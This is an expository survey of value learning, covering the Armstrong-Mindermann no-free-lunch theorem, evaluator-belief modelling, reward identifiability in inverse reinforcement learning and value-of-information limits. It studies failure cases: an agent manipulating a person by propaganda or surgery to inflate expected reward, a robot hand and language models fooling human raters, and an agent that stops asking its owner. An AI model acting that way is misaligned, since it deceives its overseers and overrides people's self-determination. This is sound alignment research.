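In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of the argument, Rohin Shah asks whether machine learning could simply learn the biases and the reward together. He gives the paper's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*, meaning that they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a minimal set will let the agent infer the rest from data.

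That hope is reasonable, because a single assumption can make a lot of data informative. Suppose the owner presses "slow" on a two-button remote 19 times out of 20, but picks the fast flight from a twelve-option menu 12 times out of 20. If the designers assume that people usually get what they want from a two-button remote, the drone can infer that she wants quiet and that long menus confuse her. It can then correct for the confusion when she uses other menus. But if they assume that people choose well from menus and badly from remotes, the same 40 choices suggest that she wants speed.

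General assumptions can also exclude the degenerate pairs. Designers might require a planner to do reasonably well for most reward functions, which excludes the indifferent and anti-rational planners. They might also require the reward function to be much simpler than the policy, which excludes the reward function that rewards whatever the person does. An agent that follows these rules could still mistake a means for an end. If someone works hard for money to support their family, the agent might infer that they value money itself, because they pursue it effectively and "more money" is a simpler goal than the family's welfare. Both requirements are consistent with the theorem, since each adds a premise that behaviour can't confirm.

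People manage to judge one another despite the theorem. If a friend walks to a café that has closed, most people assume the friend didn't know. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to humans too, so people who reach similar judgements must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Designers could try to copy those assumptions instead of inventing their own. But an agent can't obtain them just by recording what people call a mistake, because calling something a mistake is itself behaviour, and somebody has to tell the agent to trust it. People also disagree between and within cultures, so it is unclear whose judgements the agent should copy.

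### Speech and brain activity

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the agent cannot learn a person's values simply by asking, because speaking is an action like any other and the policy already includes every answer the person would give to every question. The indifferent planner produces the sentence "I want quiet" in the same way it produces a button press. Trusting what people say about their values therefore adds an assumption, though for everyday requests it is probably among the safest available.

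Brain activity isn't part of the policy, so two people who would behave identically in every situation may still differ in brain activity. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. A woman holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting very confidently. When she calls, she may want his money, or she may want him to win so that he will like her. In this hand, the reward functions for those two motives are exact negatives of each other.

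Suppose somebody could read the procedure a poker player uses to decide whether to call a man's bet. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from the man's manner and calls if it is below one half. The first procedure suggests that she wants money, and the second that she wants the man.

This reading works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of her chance of winning. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to physiological evidence, but neurons aren't labelled as parts of a computer program may be, so using that evidence requires a new premise about which brain activity represents a goal. That premise might be easier to test than one about rationality, since neuroscientists can study it in many people and animals, but a measured reward signal may not match the values the person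 would endorse.

### Small doubts and changed people

Even a prior that makes the bad pairs very improbable may not be enough, because a value learner weighs each candidate's probability by how much there is to gain. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with an agent that can change how a person behaves, by propaganda, drugs or surgery. Suppose the person is rational and would earn a total of 60 by their real reward function if left alone. The agent could make them pursue something very easy instead, which would score 100 by the altered person's apparent standard and 59.8 by the real one. The agent is 99% sure that the real reward function still applies after the change, and gives 1% to the possibility that the altered person's apparent wishes are what matter then. Altering the person therefore has an expected score of about 60.2, compared with 60 for leaving them alone, so the agent alters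 them.

Leaving the person alone is worth 60 under both possibilities. Altering them is worth 0.99 × 59.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 60.2, so the agent alters them. This doesn't influence which reward function is correct, and the agent doesn't expect to have been wrong about the person. If the person is less than perfectly rational, the agent may gain by altering them even when it is certain of their real reward function, since a perfectly rational version of them would earn more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would want to appeal to here.

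### Modelling what an evaluator believes

More recent work models one kind of mistake in detail instead of trying to learn every kind from scratch. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider people who rate an AI system's behaviour and are mistaken about what it did. They cite a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the camera angle made it look like a grasp. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models led people with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers and programs.

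If the agent knows what the evaluator believed, it can attach the rating to the believed behaviour rather than the actual behaviour. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by *features*, which are high-level properties that the evaluator cares about. Each complete course of behaviour ξ contains each feature to some degree, listed in a vector λ(ξ). After seeing an observation o, the evaluator believes that the features are present to the degrees ε(o). With R as the list of how much she likes each feature,

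actual value of ξ = λ(ξ) · R

rating of o = ε(o) · R

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The agent knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to find the actual values.

Suppose the two features are "grasps the ball" and "hovers in front of it". The front camera shows a hovering hand, but the evaluator thinks it is grasping the ball and not hovering, so she believes the features are (1, 0) and gives a rating of 1. A learner that ignores her beliefs would conclude that hovering is worth 1, while one that models them would conclude that a grasp is worth 1 and that it has no evidence yet about hovering. A side camera then shows her another attempt, in which the hand hovers and then grasps. She believes (1, 1) and gives 0.8. Subtracting the first rating from the second shows that hovering is worth −0.2, even though she has never knowingly rated hovering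 alone.

Subtraction works here because (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0). In general, if adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's belief vectors can produce λ(ξ), then the same sums of her ratings give the value of ξ. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings settle the value of every possible course of behaviour, and they prove that this holds if her beliefs cover all the feature combinations that can occur in the environment. They write what remains uncertain as

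Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of reward functions that the model allows. The *kernel*, ker E, is the set of reward functions that would give every observation a rating of zero, and Λ converts a reward function into the values of actual behaviour. The agent could add any reward function in both V and ker E to its answer without changing any rating. If doing so never changes the value of any possible behaviour either, no ambiguity remains. Designers can therefore remove ambiguity by showing the evaluator more varied observations or by allowing fewer reward functions.

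Designers can't complete an incomplete model by collecting more ratings of the same kind. Suppose an evaluator who checks computer code never notices security holes. Every belief vector then has a zero for "contains a security hole", and her ratings carry no information about how much she would mind one. If the code can contain security holes, the model stays incomplete unless the designers assume a connection between her dislike of them and other things she rates.

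Nobody has a list of an evaluator's features or an exact model of her beliefs, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. A substitute model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of actual values and ratings that the true model allows. They prove that a complete substitute that covers the true model can replace it for inferring values. Coverage holds if some linear map translates the substitute's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data, because researchers have found linear maps from the internal states of such systems to features that people can interpret.

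They call this proposal preliminary. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the evaluator's features, but it has more unknowns that her ratings must determine, so it may be harder to make complete. Because her features are unknown, designers can't directly check that the substitute covers them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this theory, which assumes that an evaluator's rating is the value, by her own standard, of what she believes happened. If she instead rated everything by the opposite of its value, the same ratings would imply −R instead of R. Lang and Forré exclude this possibility by assumption, which lets them derive exact conditions under which false beliefs do no harm.

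### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect account of someone's mistakes would not reveal their preferences about things they have never had to choose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never shown this preference, yet anyone can predict that a stranger has it. He argues that people can make such predictions because most values are means to more basic ones, and that an agent could use the same structure to infer values that nobody has demonstrated.

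His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, according to the person's beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes vaccination reduces her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

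An agent that knows how much a person dislikes flu can use the formula to predict that she will want the vaccine. It can also infer her dislike of flu from her vaccination. De Font-Reaulx objects that an ordinary utility function can't support this, because it shows that she values vaccination but not why. A learner that uses one may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. He thinks his approach should extend to unprecedented catastrophes, since they would still destroy things that people are known to care about.

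Forward inference seems more reliable, because a scorpion in the bedroom would be unwelcome under many different basic values. The planner problem recurs in backward inference. Miriam may have been vaccinated because her employer paid her to, or because she trusts her doctor and has no view about flu. De Font-Reaulx would use prior information about people's beliefs and values to choose between explanations. This is a useful normative assumption, but his paper proposes a structure and doesn't test whether an agent can learn it.

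He leaves open what an agent should do about a value that rests on a false belief. Suppose a man values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and believes smoking has no effect on his health, so smoking is worth 5 by his own beliefs. If smoking actually raises by 0.1 his chance of getting a disease he values at −1,000, then correcting his beliefs while keeping his basic values makes smoking worth 5 − 100 = −95. An agent that aims at what he would want if he were better informed would discourage him from smoking. But another man might know the risk and smoke just as much because he hardly minds the disease. If the agent observes only their smoking, it must assume something about what each man believes before it can tell which of them is making a mistake.

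## Utility functions that the available evidence cannot tell apart

Even if an agent has a correct model of how a person's values and mistakes produce their behavior, it may never learn what the person values, however long it watches them. A utility function is *identifiable* from a kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would single it out, and many utility functions are not identifiable from the evidence an agent is likely to have.

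### The only path to work

For two candidates U₁ and U₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(U₁ | h) / P(U₂ | h) = [P(h | U₁) / P(h | U₂)] × [P(U₁) / P(U₂)]

If each possible observation has the same probability under both candidates, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however long the history h becomes.

Suppose a woman walks to work every day, and the only path goes through a park. Under one candidate utility function she likes parks, and under the other she likes short routes. The designers consider the first three times as likely as the second. She would be certain to take the path under either candidate, so after ten years of walks the odds are still 3 to 1.

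Then a shortcut opens along a road, and an agent has to plan her route. If she likes parks, the park scores 10 and the shortcut 4. If she likes short routes, the park scores 2 and the shortcut 10. The designers started with odds of 3 to 1 that she likes parks, and ten years of observation have not changed those odds. The park therefore has an expected utility of 8 and the shortcut 5.5, so the agent sends her through the park. If the designers had started with odds of 1 to 3, the values would be 4 and 8.5, and the agent would choose the shortcut.

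Her own choices would soon show whether she prefers parks or short routes. Suppose a person who likes parks would take the shortcut one day in ten, and a person who likes short routes would take it nine days in ten. The odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of parks. They become 3 to 1 against the first time she takes the shortcut, and 27 to 1 against the second time. But an agent that plans her route from the first day won't see this evidence, because she never makes the choice herself.

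### Sorting reward functions into classes

Most research on this problem concerns *reward functions*, which score single steps rather than complete histories. The environment has a set of states, such as "at home" and "in the park", and each action moves the agent from one state to another with a fixed probability. Later rewards count less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The utility of a history is the sum of its discounted rewards.

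*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats a source of data as a function f. For each reward function R, f(R) is everything an observer could learn from unlimited data if R were correct, such as how often the observed person would take each action in each state. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The data can therefore at best narrow the candidates to the set of reward functions that have the same value of f as the correct one.

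This may not matter. Let g(R) be whatever the agent wants to work out from the reward function, such as the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this framework with a measure of how far apart the members of a class can be. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour.)

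The condition carries over to a value learner. Unlimited data normally rules out every class but one, and the candidates within that class keep the relative weights they had in the prior. The agent then acts on their weighted mean. If a single policy is best under every member of the class, it is also best under the mean, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing which member is correct. If the members disagree about which policy is best, the agent's choice depends on the prior. In the example, "likes parks" and "likes short routes" are in the same class while there is only one path, and the ambiguity does no harm in planning her walk until there is a second path.

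Skalse and colleagues prove that anything an agent could calculate from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so better analysis of the same data can't narrow down a class of utility functions that fit it equally well.

### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward function leaves the best behaviour the same in every environment. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

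R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the person enters a state and takes it back when they leave. The bonus is multiplied by γ because the deduction comes one step later and so counts for less.

Suppose the woman can now go to work by the park or by the road. She gets 1 for entering the park, 0 for stepping onto the road, and 10 for arriving at the office. If the road has a potential of 5, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9, then stepping onto the road now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going from the road to the office earns 10 − 5 = 5.

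| Route | First step | Second step | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, either function | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Road, original function | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Road, shaped function | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

With γ = 0.9, both functions give the same totals. In general, the bonuses and deductions along an endless path cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys stepping onto the road and dislikes leaving it, or is indifferent to both.

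In the last column, the agent learns the shaped function from her behaviour and then uses it with a different discount factor, γ = 0.5. The bonus and the deduction no longer cancel, so the agent chooses the road when the original function still favours the park. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless actions make no difference to what happens next, a source of data that can't detect potential shaping can't guarantee the right policy at any other discount factor, however close.

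### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Behaviour also can't reveal how the value of a risky step is divided among its possible results. Suppose the park path is slippery, and the woman falls on 10% of her walks. If a fall is worth −10 and a dry walk 0, the path is worth −1 on average. It is also worth −1 on average if a fall is worth 8 and a dry walk −2, since 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. A person who hates falling and a person who enjoys it would therefore use the path equally often. Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the state a step leads to. It includes any change to the reward for a step that can't happen, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

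The table gives the classes for the main kinds of evidence. A *trajectory* is a complete course of states and actions.

| What the agent observes | Changes to the reward function that the evidence can't reveal | What the agent can work out for the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any that leave the same actions optimal | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |
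| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps | The reward for every possible step |
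| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps, rescaling and, in some environments, almost any change that keeps rewards in the same order | Not always the best policy |

The first row requires the person to show *every* optimal action. If she has two equally good routes and always takes the same one, she looks like someone who strictly prefers it. An observer who doesn't know how she breaks ties can't even rule out that she is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

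Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a person who makes mistakes gives better evidence than one who never does. Mistakes help because their frequency depends on how strongly she prefers one option to another. Suppose she prefers the park to the road and the road to the bus. One reward function values them at 10, 9 and 0, and another at 10, 1 and 0. If she never errs, her choices between pairs of routes are the same under both. The two functions still differ when outcomes are uncertain, because she would prefer the road to a coin toss between the park and the bus under the first function, but would prefer the coin toss under the second. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses the park over the road 73% of the time under the first function and 99.99% under the second, so repeated choices can distinguish the two.

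This advantage depends heavily on the formula for her mistakes. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal how strong a preference is, and that their results assume each comparison is repeated without limit. The result in the fourth row also assumes she is asked some very unusual questions, including whether a single step is better than nothing at all. An alternative is to ask her directly about gambles between trajectories, because her preferences over these are enough to find the best policy even if she never makes a mistake.

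Combining two sources of evidence always helps if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources appear to leave similar ambiguities about the reward function when they all concern the same environment. If we have already watched the woman walk, asking her to rank her walks may tell us little more about whether she enjoys falling over.

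### Using the result somewhere else

Skalse and Abate show that data from a noisily rational person is enough for an agent to rank every policy correctly in the environment where it learned, provided the human model correctly describes how the person chooses. A more capable agent is likely to change its environment or face new options in it, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

Suppose the council resurfaces the park path badly, and the chance of a fall rises from 10% to 50%. The road is worth −2. The path used to be worth −1 under both reward functions, so it was the better choice under both. Now the path is worth −5 if the woman hates falling, which makes the road better, and 3 if she enjoys falling, which keeps the path better. An agent with the second reward function would also have a reason to make the path more slippery, even though that function fits everything she has ever done.

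New options cause the same problem. Nobody could take the shortcut before it opened, so the earlier evidence did not constrain the value that any reward function in the class assigned to it.

Reward functions that agree in one environment can disagree after even a small change to it. Suppose the chance of a fall rises only from 10% to 11%. A reward function that gives 1,000 for a fall and about −112 for a dry walk also assigns the old path a value of −1, but it assigns the new one a value of about 10. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a large distance means that pursuing one can lead to very poor results as measured by the other. They prove that if the probabilities in the new environment differ at all, every class contains reward functions at the maximum distance of 1.

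Their theorem concerns the worst pair in a class, and few people would take seriously a candidate that gives 1,000 for falling over. A value learner averages over the class, so it can avoid the bad result if its prior gives such candidates little weight. But the woman's protection then depends on the prior, because her behaviour is no evidence against those candidates.

The strongest form of the result also requires reward functions that can depend on where a step leads. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution disappears if the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. This restriction reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it, because "lying on the path" can be a state with its own reward, and her choice at home between the path and the road still shows only the average value of taking the path.

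### Watching a person in several environments

A change that makes ambiguity dangerous also makes the person's behaviour more informative about her utility function. If the agent can infer that the path was worth −1 to her at a 10% risk of falling and is worth −5 at a 50% risk, it has two equations for two unknowns, the utilities of a fall and a dry walk. The only solution is −10 for a fall and 0 for a dry walk.

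In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, which passes through another square, y. This behavior is consistent with a reward at x alone or at both squares. By moving the walls, the observer finds that y is also rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4 steps away.

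If the observer can arrange any environment at all, a short procedure recovers the reward of every state.

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent stay in one state or move to the other. Half the states drop out each time, which leaves the best one. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state s, offer a choice between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
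3. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, halving the remaining range each time. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the reward of s on a scale from worst to best.

The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 16 states, the observer needs four environments to find the best state, four to find the worst, and seven more to locate every other state's reward within a range of less than 0.01.

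No experiment can determine the zero point or unit of the reward scale, which are arbitrary, or exclude a reward function that is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity superficial, because an agent acts the same way whether its rewards are in dollars or cents. The same holds for a value learner once its remaining candidates differ only in zero point and unit. Until then, the candidates' scales affect its choices. A constant candidate does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every action's score.

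Amin and Singh accept that such an observer is unrealistic, and also consider one who can only add or remove walls. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that watched the agent in a single maze had an average largest error above 5. Amin and Singh also prove that a greedy observer, who always picks the environment expected to rule out the most, needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy to learn almost as much.

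*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the use of many tasks to handle new ones. It also points out that having a person act with a robot to help resolve its uncertainty doesn't remove the ambiguity if they only ever share one task.

### When two environments are enough

Nobody can rearrange a person's life as freely as a maze, but two environments may be enough if they happen to differ in the right way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what one environment leaves open when the person chooses noisily and rewards depend on the state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find. The person's choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains free. Any values v(s) fit the data, with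 the reward

r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and λ is the amount of noise in the choices.

A second environment gives another formula for the same rewards, with its own choice probabilities and values, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues show that this determines the reward function up to a constant if the environments are different enough. Using two discount factors in one environment can also work, but it would require two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience.

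Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a condition a computer can check. With n states there are 2n unknown values, n for each environment. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations, whose rank is the number of independent equations. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the rank can't exceed 2n − 1. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank equals 2n − 1. The rank reached this limit in a grid world of 100 states where the environments differed only in how often moves were randomized, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

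### What no number of environments reveals

Some features of the world change in the same way whatever the person does. The woman may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but she can't affect the weather, so sunshine adds the same amount to the utility of every course of action. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable like this, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. This is harmless while nobody can control the weather, but it matters a great deal if the agent finds a way to change it, because the woman's past walks give no evidence about which weather she wants.

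An agent can still act correctly in a new environment without identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments is enough for a third exactly when watching the person in the third would not narrow down the rewards further. They tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent. Because the agent cannot control the wind, the reward function was never identifiable. Yet after observations under four wind patterns, every reward function that fitted the data gave the best policy under any other pattern.

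Restricting the candidate utility functions also helps. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, but 799 was needed. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to identify the weights exactly. A designer who left out a fourth quantity that the firm cares about would get an equally definite but wrong answer.

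These results give good reason to collect evidence from varied situations, though they assume that the person wants the same things in all of them and that the observer knows how each environment works. Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in the estimated probabilities can change the rank, and they provide a stricter test that allows for such errors. A harder problem is that people can't be observed in situations that don't exist yet, and the situations a powerful agent might create are the ones in which its candidate utility functions are most likely to conflict. If the agent's model of humans is correct, it could fill part of this gap by asking people about imagined cases. For example, the woman could have said years ago whether she would take a shortcut if there were one, provided someone had asked her.

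## Questions the agent has no reason to ask

Asking the woman about a shortcut takes up her time, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will ask only if it expects the answer to be worth more than that time. A value learner therefore misses some evidence because it decides that the evidence isn't worth collecting.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting, compared with acting now. Let k be a possible answer to a question, P(k) its probability, and EU(a | k) the expected utility of action a after hearing it. If asking costs nothing,

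value of information = Σ_k P(k) · max_a EU(a | k) − max_a EU(a)

where max_a picks the highest value that any available action can reach.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this quantity is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Let a* be the best action without the answer. An agent that asks can ignore the answer and do a*, so after each answer its best action is at least as good as a*. The same is true on average over all the answers. The quantity is above zero only if some possible answer would make another action better than a*.

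Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out what the theorem assumes. Asking the question must take no money or time and lose the agent no opportunities. The agent must maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, and expect to go on doing both. Asking must also not affect anything that determines how well the agent's actions turn out. This last condition fails for an agent that avoids its programmer because it foresees the answer "cake", since asking would change which utility function is correct.

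Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a well-behaved agent if it can't tell exactly what it has learned. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. At a glance you can read the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks good but loses. The same thing happens at every position, so you would do better not to look. The example works only if you don't know which three positions remain, because otherwise you could infer that the hand is at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this description of the evidence.

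The value learner's formulas avoid the problem by assuming that the agent knows its history h exactly. Unclear evidence alone doesn't cause the problem either. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) proves the same result for an agent that is unsure what it observed and adjusts its probabilities accordingly. A well-designed value learner can therefore safely ask the few questions that are free.

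### A question that costs too much

Suppose the drone has to leave its owner's sandwich either at the door or on the balcony. She collects it after the drone has gone and never comments. The "door" candidate has probability 0.95 and the "balcony" candidate 0.05, and each assigns utility 1 to a delivery in the place it is named after and 0 to any other. The drone can find out which candidate is correct by phoning her at work, which lowers utility by c under both.

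For a single delivery, going to the door without asking has an expected utility of 0.95. Asking guarantees a delivery in the right place, with a utility of 1 − c. The drone should therefore ask only if c is below 0.05. Over n deliveries, the comparison is between 0.95n and n − c, so the limit on c is 0.05n.

If c = 1 and the drone expects to make ten deliveries, the limit is 0.5, so it doesn't ask. It won't ask later either. Each delivery leaves its posterior for "door" at 0.95 and reduces the number of deliveries an answer could improve, so asking is worth 0.45 after the first delivery and 0.40 after the second. If the probabilities are accurate, the owner wants the balcony in 5% of cases, and the drone then gets every delivery wrong.

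A longer life gives the agent more reason to ask, but even an endless one may not be enough if the agent discounts the future. If each delivery counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 deliveries, and the drone will again ask only if asking loses it less than 0.5 units of utility. If asking loses it 1 unit, the discount factor has to exceed 0.95 before the drone will ask.

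The drone is right not to ask, given its own probabilities. Being wrong in 5% of cases loses it 0.5 utility on average, while asking would lose it 1. But the drone is using its prior to decide whether to test that prior. Suppose 30% of owners like this one actually want the balcony, and the designers wrote 0.05 by mistake. The answer is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, three times what the drone would lose by asking, but the drone still values it at 0.5. The more overconfident an agent's prior is, the less utility the agent will give up for evidence that could correct it.

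The loss from asking can have the same problem, because it also depends on the utility function. Suppose the owner doesn't mind phone calls, but the drone gives a probability of 0.1 to a candidate that counts each call as a loss of 10. Calling then has an expected loss of 1, which is enough to stop the drone from making the call that would have shown she doesn't mind.

An unreliable answer can be worth nothing even when asking for it has no downside. Suppose the drone can ask a neighbour, who names the right place 90% of the time. If the neighbour says "balcony", the probability of the balcony candidate rises from 0.05 to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. The drone would still go to the door, so the answer has no value. Now suppose there are two such neighbours whose mistakes are independent. If both say "balcony", its probability rises to 0.81 and the drone changes its plan. Asking both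 is worth 0.031 per delivery, although asking either one alone is worth nothing. A drone that asks a question only if that question is worth something by itself will ask neither neighbour.

### Sellers who stop experimenting

Economists have studied similar failures since the 1970s, mostly with a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated the seller's choice as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler who chooses among slot machines, or "arms", and learns about a machine only by playing it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarize his result as showing that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

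Bad luck early on can cause this. Suppose the drone can fly along a street, where it arrives on time half the time, or along a river, where its success rate is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. It counts each flight for 0.9 times as much as the one before. It tries the river first, since both routes look equally good and the river might be better. If the first two flights fail, the probability that the river is the 80% route falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. Trying the river a third time would lower the expected utility of that flight by 0.26. Even if that flight settled the question, the expected gain on all later flights would be only 0.16, so the drone never tries the river again. If the river is the better route, a drone following the best policy makes this mistake with a probability of at least 0.04.

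Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that the problem can also arise when the agent has many choices. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to certainty about the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in only some of their cases. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent eventually obtains the highest payoff.

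Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller can choose any price in a range and can still stop learning which of two models is correct. The seller knows that one of them is. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under model 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under model 1. The best price is 0.78 under model 0 and 1.33 under model 1. At a price of 1, both models give a probability of 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either model. A *myopic* seller, who always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer, charges exactly 1 when the probability of model 1 is two-thirds. The seller's belief and price then never change.

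A seller who starts with another belief can drift towards two-thirds, and in this example the belief can never cross that value. Starting from 0.5, the belief always ends up at two-thirds if model 1 is correct, and half the time if model 0 is correct. Overall, the seller fails to learn the truth in three cases out of four. The loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. In simulations with 500 customers, it reached about the ideal profit from 27 of them.

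Looking ahead reduces the danger but doesn't always remove it. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) give conditions under which an agent that gives the future little weight can end up holding such a belief permanently, even if it fully accounts for the benefits of experimenting. They note that an agent that cares a great deal about the future will generally avoid actions that teach it almost nothing.

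### When the agent never sees its payoff

A seller sees the money come in, and a gambler sees what the machine pays out. A value learner is worse off in this respect, because its observations don't show how much utility it has produced. The table compares three versions of the drone over ten deliveries, with c = 1.

| What the drone does | Utility if she wants the door | Utility if she wants the balcony | Expected utility |
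|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks and never sees the result | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Asks before the first delivery | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sees the utility of each delivery | 10 | 9 | 9.95 |

A drone that can see its payoff makes one delivery to the door, gets 0, and delivers to the balcony from then on. Its initial ignorance wastes only that one delivery, however many it makes. If it can't see its payoff, the loss grows with the number of deliveries.

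A value learner can be permanently wrong about the value of the action it keeps taking. In contrast, a bandit learner that settles on one machine eventually knows what that machine pays, so it can be permanently wrong only about the machines it has stopped playing. The stuck seller likewise knows that half of customers buy at a price of 1.

Learning can also remain incomplete when an agent is uncertain which utility function is correct. In Loertscher and McLennan's model, the reward depends on the action and an unknown parameter, while the agent updates on a separate outcome that need not reveal the reward. The parameter could be which candidate utility function is correct, and the outcome could be a person's reaction. Their result then applies if there are finitely many candidates, actions vary continuously, and there is an action after which each reaction has the same probability under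 every candidate. The correct candidate must also not depend on what the agent does, and the rest of their set-up must fit.

Positive results about pricing carry over to value learning if they concern evidence rather than payoffs. Harrison and colleagues prove that if the probability of a sale under the two models always differs by more than some fixed amount, the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast. The same holds for a value learner with two candidate utility functions if each action leads to a yes-or-no reaction whose probability differs enough between the candidates. But this assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that the likelihood describes people's reactions accurately.

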